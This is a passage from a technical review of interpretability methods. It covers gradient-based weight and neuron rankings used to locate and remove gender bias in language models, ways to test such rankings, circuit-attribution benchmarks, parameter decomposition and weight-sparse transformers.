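3. Split each weight matrix, and both gradients with it, into rows or columns. BERT's 110 million weights form about 114,000 rows or 88,000 columns.
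4. For each row (or column), calculate the cosine between its two gradients, and rank the rows with the lowest cosine first.
5. Change the weights in the top-ranked rows by a small step that makes the stereotyped pronoun less likely, and leave all other weights alone. The stereotyped pronoun is the one that news text more often uses for that occupation.

Yu and colleagues repeat the ranking for every batch of 64 pairs. An invented example with rows of two weights shows which rows rank highest.

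| What the row does | Gradient of p("he") | Gradient of p("she") | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both pronouns more likely | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 1 |
| Moves probability between "he" and "she" | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | −1 |
| The same, but a thousand times more weakly | (0.003, 0.004) | (−0.003, −0.004) | −1 |

The contrast removes whatever the two sentences share. The sentences are identical when the pronoun is hidden, so differences in length, topic or wording cannot confound the comparison, as they can with a badly matched control prompt. A row that only makes the model expect a pronoun rather than a noun has a cosine of 1 and ranks last.

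The contrast cannot remove anything that distinguishes "he" from "she" in general. A row that produces "he" after "the king" may also move probability between the pronouns in the sentence about the professor. If it does, its cosine is −1, the same as for a row that carries only the stereotype. The training set cannot separate the two kinds of row because all its pairs are about occupations and none includes a factually gendered sentence.

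The cosine can also be uninformative when the two pronouns take up nearly all of the probability. In an example from the paper, BERT gives "his" 0.92 and "her" 0.07 for a surgeon's patient. Almost any change that lowers one must raise the other, so the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions in most rows. The order of those rows depends on their small effects on the remaining 1% of the probability, which has little to do with gender.

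The last row of the table ties for first place although it barely affects the pronouns. Yu and colleagues ignore gradient length because it depends heavily on unrelated values. Their method can therefore select weak rows, although the update then changes them very little.

### Results in masked models

The main test used StereoSet, a benchmark in which each sentence has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical version. The stereotype score is the share of cases where the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50% is ideal. The language score is the share where it assigns a higher probability to a meaningful version than to the nonsensical one. The table compares the original models with versions where PCGU updated selected rows and versions where the same procedure updated all the weights.

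| Model | Stereotype score: original, selected rows, all weights | Language score: original, selected rows, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 51.4%, 49.6%, 48.5% | 77.2%, 76.8%, 65.1% |
| BERT, cased | 56.9%, 53.4%, 51.3% | 87.3%, 83.7%, 59.6% |
| RoBERTa | 62.5%, 57.0%, 54.2% | 91.7%, 83.9%, 68.3% |
| ALBERT | 50.0%, 48.1%, 48.4% | 56.7%, 53.7%, 44.5% |

By this measure, only cased BERT and RoBERTa had much bias to remove, and PCGU removed about half of it. On a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa's preference for stereotyped sentences fell only slightly, from 59.3% to 58.4%.

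Updating every weight damaged the models' language far more than PCGU did, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that not all weights contribute equally to bias. But PCGU changed only 3,000 rows in cased BERT, less than 3% of the total, and changing fewer weights should do less damage wherever they are. Updating an equal number of random rows would be a better comparison. Yu and colleagues come closest to this when they briefly remark that selecting individual weights at random gave results similar to updating all of them.

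The direction of the update mattered as well as its location. In one variant, Yu and colleagues checked which pronoun the model preferred in each sentence and pushed the two pronouns' probabilities together. They still ranked rows by cosine, but the stereotype scores stayed close to those of the original models. The improvement therefore depended on always pushing against the pronoun that news text favours.

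PCGU trained only on gender and occupations, yet the stereotype scores for race and religion also changed. That could mean different kinds of bias share weights, but Yu and colleagues consider it just as possible that the changes are noise.

### From pronouns to option letters

Most current models predict only the next token, so the demographic term has to come at the end of the text. In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) adapted PCGU to such models using questions from the bias benchmark BBQ. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't contain the answer, so answering "the woman" relies on a stereotype. "Woman" took two tokens and "man" only one, which made their gradients awkward to compare, so Dige and colleagues labelled the people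 A and B and compared the gradients for those letters.

The two outputs now differ in their letter as well as in the group they refer to, so a row that only moves probability from "A" to "B" can rank first. If the stereotyped answer is A as often as B, these letter preferences should partly cancel over a batch. But the retrained models sometimes produced strings of As and Bs in the middle of ordinary text, which suggests that the update changed weights that control the letters themselves.

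The study's preprint tested for bias with CrowS-Pairs. The published version, *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (2024), used RedditBias, which compares how well a model predicts matched sentences about two groups. A higher score means a clearer difference between the groups.

| Model | Preprint: stereotyped sentence preferred | Preprint: perplexity | Published: RedditBias score | Published: perplexity |
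|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65.6% → 62.9% | 16.4 → 17.1 | 2.18 → 2.30 | 16.4 → 16.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 67.0% → 56.5% | 14.3 → 17.1 | 3.44 → 3.68 | 14.3 → 14.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 68.1% → 62.4% | 12.3 → 14.6 | 3.18 → 3.31 | 12.3 → 12.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 66.7% → 61.3% | 8.8 → 10.8 | 7.17 → 1.14 | 8.8 → 10.5 |

Bias fell in all four models in the preprint but only in LLaMA-2 in the published version. Besides the choice of benchmark, a change in the update may help explain the difference. The preprint lowered the probability of the stereotyped letter, while the published version raised the probability of the other letter, often updating a smaller share of the rows. Perplexity hardly changed for OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B in the published version, so the update may have been too weak to have much effect on them.

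The preprint also contains a rough test of the ranking, because Dige and colleagues varied the share of rows they updated. Below 20%, they saw no change in bias. In LLaMA-2, updating the top 20% reduced bias only slightly, and updating the top 25% reduced it sharply. If the highest-ranked rows carried most of the bias, updating them should have produced most of the reduction, and including lower-ranked rows should have added little. Dige and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not account for how easily a row can be changed. An update may also have to reach a certain size before it changes the model's preferences, so the result does not prove that the lower-ranked rows mattered more.

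LLaMA-2's accuracy on open trivia questions fell as PCGU updated more rows, from 62.0% before the update to 58.7% with 20% of rows updated, 49.0% with 25%, 25.0% with 35% and zero with 40%.

Methods that do not rank weights often did better overall. One trains a copy of the model on biased text, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Another trains the model to prefer anti-stereotyped responses to stereotyped ones. On LLaMA-2, these methods lowered the RedditBias score to 5.34 and 5.17, a much smaller reduction than PCGU's, but perplexity rose only to 9.5 and 8.9. Dige and colleagues prefer both methods to PCGU because the methods reduce bias while leaving the models able to write. Evidently, bias can be reduced without finding the weights responsible for it.

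### Neurons that widen a gap

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, ranked neurons instead of rows, using a score called integrated gap gradients. Their prompts ask for the demographic group of someone described by an approving or disapproving adjective, such as "The Gender of this lonely person is" followed by a blank. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "female" and "male", the score of a neuron with activation a is

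score = a × average of ∂ abs(p₁ − p₂)/∂a,

where the average runs over the same 20-step path from zero that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons. They differentiated the probability of a single answer instead. If only one neuron moves along the path, the score approximates how much the gap shrinks when that neuron goes to zero.

An invented example shows the advantage of using the gap.

| Change | p("female") | p("male") | Gap |
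|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Neuron U set to zero | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Neuron V set to zero | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

U makes both words more likely, perhaps because it responds to any question about gender. Dai and colleagues' score would give it 0.10 for each word, but its gap score is 0. V has a gap score of 0.15 because the gap depends on it. Like PCGU, the gap score removes what the two answers share.

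However, the adjective does not always cause the gap. Suppose the gap in favor of "male" is the same for a lonely person, a brave person and a person with no description. The gap may still be undesirable, but it is not specific to lonely people. A neuron responsible for this general bias would score high on all three prompts. Comparing the gap with and without the adjective would distinguish a general bias from one caused by the adjective.

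Liu and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero or doubling them. On the prompts about gender with negative adjectives, zeroing narrowed the gap by 23% and doubling widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. These results are good evidence that the selected neurons affect the gap, although the test measures nearly the same quantity that the score estimates. The test doesn't show what else the neurons do, and zeroing them might also have narrowed the gap between "he" and "she" after "the king".

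Liu and colleagues ran this check on FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text altered to reduce stereotypes. FairBERTa had about as many "social bias neurons" as RoBERTa, but many of them were in the earliest layers instead of the last few. They suspect that neurons near the output have more influence on biased answers, which would explain why the shift helped. Whatever the reason, the number of these neurons is a poor measure of a model's bias.

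*GRADIEND* (2025) trains a small network to compress a model's gradients for gendered words into a single number, then expand that number into a change to the model's weights. It adds this change to the model in different amounts and measures whether the model's predictions become more masculine, more feminine or more balanced. This test shows whether the learned change controls gender, but it can't distinguish a change that affects only stereotypes from one that controls gender in general.

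### Starting from an intervention

Some researchers skip the gradient and measure effects directly. An early example, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), studied gender bias in GPT-2. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change in the input into parts that pass through different components. For example, the total effect of changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" is the shift in the balance between "he" and "she". The indirect effect is the part of that shift that passes through one neuron. Researchers measure it by activation patching, in which they keep "nurse" in the prompt but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the "man" prompt.

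Suppose the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" is −2 on the nurse prompt and 4 on the man prompt, so the total effect is 6. If patching one neuron on the nurse prompt raises the difference from −2 to −1.5, its indirect effect is 0.5. Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

The word "man" is male by definition, while "nurse" is associated with women only by stereotype. A neuron that is inactive for "nurse" and active for "man" can have a large indirect effect without playing any part in the stereotype about nurses. Replacing "nurse" with "mechanic" instead of "man" would compare two stereotypes. An exact intervention can therefore fail to separate stereotyped gender from factual gender, just as a gradient can, because the problem comes from the choice of prompts.

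### Separating stereotypes from the meaning of words

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a benchmark to measure this entanglement. It sorts prompts by what the gender of the answer depends on: a pronoun, an explicit word such as "female", a first name, a noun such as "sister", or a stereotype about an occupation or trait. They treat the first four as factual, though they acknowledge that a name is an imperfect guide to gender. "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both lead the model towards "she", but only the first has a factual basis. The benchmark has 91,490 prompts, and they used 6,992 of them to study Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

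They first looked for circuits. They scored each connection between components by multiplying the difference in its source's activation between two prompts by an averaged gradient, computed with five steps instead of Liu and colleagues' 20. They then kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections for the circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's original performance. The table shows how well Llama's circuits for predicting "he" or "she" worked on each type of prompt.

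| Circuit found with | Performance recovered on stereotyped prompts | Performance recovered on factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped prompts | 89% | 87% to 97% |
| Factual prompts | 55% to 75% | 70% to 96% |

A circuit found with stereotyped prompts works very well on factual prompts, but circuits found with factual prompts work less well on stereotyped ones. This would happen if a stereotyped answer needed everything that a factual one needs, plus a link from the occupation to a gender. It would also happen if the stereotype circuit were larger, since a larger circuit is likely to recover more of any related task.

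On prompts that ask for "male" or "female", the circuit for stereotypes fully recovered the model's performance when a pronoun determined the gender, although only 8% of the connections in either circuit were in both. The reverse transfer recovered 42%. Size may explain these results, since a small circuit mostly inside a much larger one would produce all three figures. Veloso and Schütze also report that circuits for predicting "male" or "female" worked nearly as well on pronouns as on their own kind of task, recovering an average of 72.9% and 77.2% respectively.

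The prompt pairs may also exaggerate the overlap. To find the circuit for a stereotype, Veloso and Schütze replaced the feminine-stereotyped subject with "male", or the masculine-stereotyped one with "woman", much as "nurse" was replaced with "man" in the earlier study. Both the stereotyped and the factual circuits therefore come from comparisons that involve a factually gendered word, and some of the connections they share may be there to process that word.

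### Zeroing the top neurons

The experiment on neurons avoids this problem because it uses single prompts. Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons with Dai and colleagues' version of integrated gradients. The top 100 neurons for answering "male" or "female" from a stereotype and the top 100 for answering from a noun such as "sister" had 57 neurons in common in Llama and 76 in Olmo.

They then ablated the top 50 neurons for stereotyped answers and tested both kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the model preferred the expected word, which is the stereotyped word on the first kind of prompt and the correct word on the second.

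| Activations of the 50 neurons | Llama: stereotyped, factual | Olmo: stereotyped, factual |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.8%, 100% | 77.5%, 98.9% |
| Set to zero | 52.5%, 89.6% | 66.3%, 93.4% |
| Set to their average | 68.8%, 98.9% | 61.3%, 73.1% |

Every ablation in the table made stereotyped answers less common, and every one also cost some factual answers. The cost varied a great deal with the type of ablation. Zeroing was worse for factual gender in Llama, and averaging was much worse in Olmo. (The stereotyped figures move in steps of 1.25 percentage points, so they probably come from only 80 prompts.)

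In Llama, the stereotyped answers fell by 26 points and the factual ones by only 10, probably because the model was more confident of the factual answers to begin with. The neurons seem to carry a gender signal that the model uses whether or not a sentence contains a gender cue, rather than mainly for stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze used another benchmark, DiFair, to measure the gap in probability between the top masculine word and the top feminine one. Zeroing the 50 neurons shrank Llama's gap by 66% both in sentences with a gender cue and in sentences without one. In Olmo, it shrank by 45% and 50%.

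The effect disappeared when Veloso and Schütze excluded the shared neurons. They zeroed 50 neurons that ranked high only for stereotypes, and none of Llama's preferences changed on either kind of prompt. This is the study's best evidence that the high-scoring neurons include no separable group for stereotypes. Many low-scoring neurons could still each contribute a little, and the excluded neurons were probably the most influential ones for any task.

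The damage extended beyond gender. Veloso and Schütze zeroed five top-ranked neurons in Olmo and examined its ten most probable next words on stereotyped prompts that call for a pronoun. The number of personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while verbs rose from 232 to 344. Some of the five neurons evidently help the model choose a pronoun of any gender over other kinds of words.

A gap score might have ranked such neurons low, like neuron U, so the GKnow results do not directly test integrated gap gradients or PCGU. The same objection about factual gender can still be raised against those methods, but GKnow selected its neurons differently, so its results cannot show how much damage those methods would do.

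Common benchmarks can miss this loss completely. On StereoSet, zeroing the 50 neurons in Llama lowered the share of stereotyped choices from 65.4% to 60.6% and raised the share of anti-stereotyped ones from 20.2% to 23.1%. A researcher who ran only this test would see a modest success, because StereoSet is not designed to measure whether a model gets factual gender right. The test includes nonsensical endings, which the model chose slightly more often after the change. These can reveal general damage, but they don't detect fluent errors such as using "he" for a queen. Veloso and Schütze conclude that researchers should not rely on unfiltered ablation alone to remove gender bias.

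### Are they "bias neurons"?

"Bias neuron" can mean that a neuron influences biased answers, that those answers depend on it, or that it is specific to bias. Liu and colleagues' intervention supports the first claim and, for the size of the gap, partly supports the second. The intervention does not test the third claim, and the GKnow results are evidence against it for neurons selected by ordinary integrated gradients.

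Olmo has a neuron in its final layer that pushes "she", "her" and "woman" in the opposite direction to "spokesman" and "handsome". It ranks high for pronouns that follow from a name, from a noun and from a stereotype. If earlier layers have already linked "nurse" to "female", this neuron may only help turn that link into a pronoun, just as a knowledge neuron may only help write "Dublin", so "gender neuron" would be a safer description. A neuron in the second-to-last feed-forward layer would be no easier to label, because the label depends on the information that reaches the neuron.

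One could argue that an edit can usefully reduce a model's bias without being specific to it. Suppose the logit for "female" exceeds the logit for the neutral word "person" by 1 for a nurse and by 5 for a mother, and a group of shared neurons contributes 2 to each difference. Removing these neurons changes the differences to −1 and 3, so the model now outputs "person" for the nurse and still outputs "female" for the mother, even though the neurons contributed equally to both.

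With the neurons set to zero, Llama preferred the neutral word on 30% of the stereotyped prompts, up from none, and preferred the opposite gender slightly less often. On the factual prompts, about 5% of its answers became neutral and another 5% named the wrong gender. Setting the neurons to their average instead caused almost no factual errors, but it removed less of the stereotype and mostly replaced it with the opposite gender.

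The reply is a sound defence of an edit, provided the researcher has measured how much the edit worsens the model's performance on factually gendered prompts. It does not show that the bias is located in the edited neurons. How much loss is acceptable depends on the use. A program that sorts job applications by experience can probably work without the information that a duchess is a woman, but a translation program needs it.

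## How to test a gradient ranking, and methods that learn the ranking instead

A gradient score predicts the effect of changing a weight, so experiments can check it. Suppose a researcher ranks a model's weights by w × ∂m/∂w on prompts that call London the capital of Poland, where m is the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Warsaw". The researcher then claims that the 1,000 top-ranked weights make the model follow false statements. This claim could be wrong in several ways, and each test below rules out one.

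### Seven tests in order

| Test | False conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the selected weights to zero and measure m | "High scores mean large effects", when the first-order estimates are wrong |
| 2. Zero random weights of similar size from the same matrices | "These weights are special", when any similar 1,000 would do the same damage |
| 3. Remove the weights one at a time as well as together | "This weight does nothing", when another weight hides its effect |
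| 4. Restore only the selected weights in a model that lacks the behaviour | "These weights produce the behaviour", when they supply only one of the things it needs |
| 5. Use new prompts | "These weights handle false statements", when they handle one wording or format |
| 6. Test unrelated abilities | "These weights are specific to the behaviour", when the whole model relies on them |
| 7. Repeat the selection with new data | "These particular weights matter", when another sample would have picked others |

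One random set is too few for the second test. If the researcher zeroes 20 random sets and the selected weights lower m more than any of them, luck alone would produce that result about 1 time in 21. The random weights should come from the same matrices as the selected ones and be similar in size, as they were in the sycophancy study, because zeroing a large weight in the last layer can easily do more damage than zeroing a small one elsewhere. Random neurons should also have activations similar to those of the selected neurons.

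The third test needs to remove weights both one at a time and together, because individual removal misses redundancy and joint removal misses cancellation. For example, if weight A adds 5 to m and weight B subtracts 5, zeroing either one changes m by 5, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, count both parts as important in such a case, even though the model can do without the pair. Nobody can test every combination of 1,000 weights, but zeroing random halves of the set would reveal many of these cases.

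Testing sufficiency is harder with weights than with activations. Zeroing the billions of other weights would break the model, so researchers must instead copy only the selected weights into a version that lacks the behaviour, such as the model before fine-tuning. With neurons, researchers can set every neuron outside the selection to its average activation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this in small models and found that the selected neurons alone preserved performance on the task. Ablating only those neurons severely harmed performance, so they were also necessary.

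A test on reworded prompts should also include new prompts with the original wording, because a circuit that fails on the reworded ones may fail for reasons unrelated to the wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how well circuits found on one variant of a task worked on others, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model. Of 59 circuits found by a gradient method, 17 recovered less than 0.3 of the model's performance even on test data from their own variant, and four did no better than a fully ablated model.

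Averages over prompts can also hide failures. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a circuit that reproduces a model well on average can vary greatly in how well it does so from prompt to prompt, even when researchers find a separate circuit of fixed size for each prompt. The paper attributes most of the bad results to how the measure interacts with the distribution of scores across connections, so a bad result on one prompt is weak evidence that the selection left out something important.

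The sixth test should include a general knowledge exam, but also check the abilities closest to the behaviour, which are most at risk. For example, someone who removes weights to stop a model from following false statements should check whether it can still learn true ones from its prompt.

The last test needs a measure of how much two selections agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both selections divided by the number in either. Two lists of 1,000 weights with 847 in common, as for Llama in the sycophancy study, have an index of 847/1,153, or 0.73. If the index is low, neither selection can be called "the" set responsible, but the selected weights may still matter, because two different sets can both be sufficient.

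### A benchmark for whole rankings

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark turns the test of sufficiency into a score for a whole ranking. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced it in *MIB* to check whether new methods are real improvements. One of its two tracks compares methods for locating the components, or the connections between components, that matter most for a task, such as choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, doing arithmetic, or answering multiple-choice science questions. The other compares methods for finding where a model represents a concept.

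The benchmark uses pairs of prompts, as activation patching does. Take the Colosseum prompt paired with the Eiffel Tower prompt, and let d be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The benchmark keeps the k top-ranked parts as they are on the Colosseum prompt, gives all the others their values from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and computes

faithfulness = (d with k parts kept − d with none kept) / (d with all kept − d with none kept).

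Suppose d is 4 with every part kept and −6 with none. If keeping the top 1% of parts gives a d of 2, faithfulness is (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8. The benchmark repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the parts to all of them, plots faithfulness against size, and uses the area under the curve as the ranking's score.

Arora and colleagues find two flaws in this score. First, faithfulness has no upper limit. If the top 10% of parts give a d of 9, faithfulness is 15/10 = 1.5, because the selection leaves out parts that make "Paris" more likely. Such high values can offset very low ones at other sizes. Second, large selections dominate the area. Selections of 50% to 100% of the parts account for half of it, and those below 1% account for less than a hundredth. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 between 50% and 100%.

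They therefore add a second measure, compactness, based on the share of prompts for which the kept parts still favour the right answer. It averages this share over sizes of the kept part on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. It can't exceed 1, but it misses effects too small to change the answer.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best at locating circuits. A later competition used the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

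### Matryoshka Attribution

A learned mask is a set of numbers, one for each part, that say how much of the part to keep. Training adjusts the numbers until the kept parts do the task well. Earlier methods learned a mask for one size at a time, so a ranking over all sizes took many training runs. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the whole ranking in one run:

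1. Give every part a score of zero.
2. Draw a random pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of parts to keep.
3. Turn the scores into a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each part and a total of k.
4. Run the model with each part's activation blended from the two prompts. A mask value of 0.7 means 70% of the value it computes on the first prompt and 30% of its value from the second.
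5. Use backpropagation to adjust the scores so that the model favours the first prompt's answer more, then return to step 2.

The mask value for a part with score s is sigmoid(s + c), where c is the number that makes the values add up to the budget k. For three parts with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every value without changing the order, so each selection contains all the smaller ones.

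The updates use the same ingredients as gradient scores. Let a be a part's activation on the first prompt, a′ its value from the second, and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the part's score is

∂L/∂s = α(1 − α) × (G − average of G), with G = (a − a′) × ∂L/∂a,

where α is the part's mask value. G is the first-order estimate of a patch, also known as input-times-gradient, computed in the partly blended model. The factor α(1 − α) is largest for parts near the boundary between kept and replaced, so these parts' scores move most.

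At the first step, all the scores are zero, so all the mask values equal k/N, where k is the budget and N is the number of parts. Each budget therefore puts the model at a single point on the path between the two prompts, and choosing budgets at random samples points along the whole path. Arora and colleagues prove that the average first update under plain gradient descent equals a version of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path most and subtracts the average over parts. After that update, the scores diverge, and each new gradient comes from a model in which the low-ranked parts are already mostly replaced. This lets the method account for interactions between parts.

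The learning makes a large difference. The table gives averages on the benchmark's validation data for rankings of attention heads and feed-forward layers.

| Method | Runs per task | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 100 to 1,000 backward passes | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Patching each part in turn | 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes | 1.15 | 0.41 |
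| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 backward passes | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Without the learning, Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. GIM, which changes backpropagation to counter self-repair, scored 1.31. Patching each part in turn measures that part's individual effect exactly, yet it gave a worse ranking than integrated gradients on both measures. This would make sense if many parts interact.

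Arora and colleagues also compared removing connections one at a time with removing many together, using a toy network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The network has only 16 hidden units, so training leaves it with many input-output connections the task doesn't need. Matryoshka Attribution and a gradient method both predicted the effect of removing one connection almost perfectly. But when the researchers removed all but the top-ranked connections, Matryoshka Attribution's learned ranking did best, and some of the subsets it selected had a lower loss than the complete network.

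On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses secret test data, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 for rankings of connections, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A ranking that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected connections usually favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The method is trained to maximise this preference, measured as a difference between logits, which encourages leaving out connections that work against the right answer even though the model uses them.

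For connections, the default version of Matryoshka Attribution scored 6.59 on the benchmark's measure on the validation data, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients scored higher on compactness, 0.93 to 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often closed most of that gap. The learned ranking's advantage on the leaderboard is therefore a weaker reason to prefer it when looking for a very small circuit.

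The learned ranking gives the order in which to add parts to reproduce a behaviour, which may differ from their order of importance in the intact model. If parts A and B do the same job, adding B gains little once A is in, so B can rank low even though the model uses both. Deleting A alone might change nothing, because B is still there. The ranking also varies somewhat between training runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.04, but for Llama on one set of science questions it was 0.43.

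Researchers can also use the method to find which of the weight changes made by fine-tuning are responsible for a new behaviour.

### Decomposing the weights

All the methods so far rank parts of the model's architecture, such as weights, neurons and heads. A model's learned mechanisms may not match any of these. For example, a layer might have a weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which is the sum of a matrix P, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and a matrix Q, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

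| Input | Output of P | Output of Q | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

Each input uses only one of the two matrices, so removing the other does not change the output for that input. But all four weights belong to both matrices, and zeroing any of them changes the output for both inputs. A ranking of the four weights cannot reveal this structure, however accurate the scores are.

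Parameter decomposition searches for matrices like P and Q, called components, that meet four conditions:

- The components add up to the model's actual weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, instead trains a neural network to predict which components the model does not need, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of those components. Braun and colleagues describe the successor as more scalable. The third condition is also a good reason to replace gradients, because it concerns large removals in every combination, and gradients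 can miss their effects when the output is saturated.

Random removals may never include the combination that does the most damage. In May 2026, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition, a version that searches for that combination. For each component and each token, a network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method may then scale the component down to any fraction between g and 1, so it can completely remove a component with an importance of 0. It uses gradients to search within these limits for the fractions that change the output most. It then runs the model with those fractions to measure the actual change, and trains the components and the importance predictions to make that change smaller.

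The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Some of the components they found in the attention layers spanned several heads, so a ranking of heads would have split them up. They also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This is a promising proof of concept in a very small model. The researchers are not confident that their way of rewarding simplicity is best, and a different choice could produce different components.

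### Models with few weights

One can also train a model so that its ordinary weights are better units of analysis. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and there are fewer weights for a behaviour to be spread across.

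They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models (ordinary models with nearly all weights in use) that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the other detects whether it is single or double, and the head copies that information to the end of the string.

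Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a model's behavior on new prompts. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine how many brackets to close. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is a harder test of an explanation than an ablation on the original prompts.

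This method requires training a new model, which is very inefficient. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They have preliminary results on using a sparse model to help explain an existing dense one by linking the two.

### When a single weight matters

Even a well-tested ranking usually covers only one behaviour. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters across all the text a model might see. They zeroed the weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules describing what those tokens have in common. Each rule is a short code snippet, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

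They checked the rules by conditional ablation, which removes a weight in some places and keeps it in others. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. If L is the loss when the model keeps the weight only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's benefit comes from where the rule applies. The inverse score uses the same formula but keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply, so it should be near 0. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the rule about "import" and "from" had a recovery of 1 and an inverse score of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse score of at most 0.25. They also require the rule to apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that applied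 to every token would pass without explaining anything.

The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
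| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because those models have the same design and training text. On the text that produced the rules, the sparse model looks less than twice as interpretable as the dense one, but over ten new samples it looks more than six times as interpretable.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also calculated how much of the variation in scores between weights would remain after removing the variation between text samples. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% remained. In Pythia-70m, only 47% did, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights came from the choice of text. These figures describe how stable the scores for rules are, and a gradient ranking of the same weights could be more or less stable. Part of the difference between the sparse models and Pythia-70m may come from the size of the effects,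 because few weights in the dense models raised the loss by as much as 0.0001, and random error matters more when the effect is small.

A rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it does there, and the rules in this study can refer only to nearby tokens. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates. Even so, rules for individual weights can capture detail that a label for a whole neuron hides. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and different incoming weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

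### Costs, and when a gradient ranking is enough

Most of the seven tests need nearly as little compute as the gradient ranking, because they treat the selected weights as a single set. Zeroing that set and each of 20 random sets on 500 prompts takes 10,500 forward passes, or less than two minutes at a hundred passes a second. Removing each of 1,000 weights separately on the same prompts takes 500,000 passes, or about 83 minutes. Conditional ablation takes far more compute per weight, since checking 100 rules can mean running the model over the text 200 times. Parameter decomposition and sparse models require substantial training before anyone can use them to study a behaviour.

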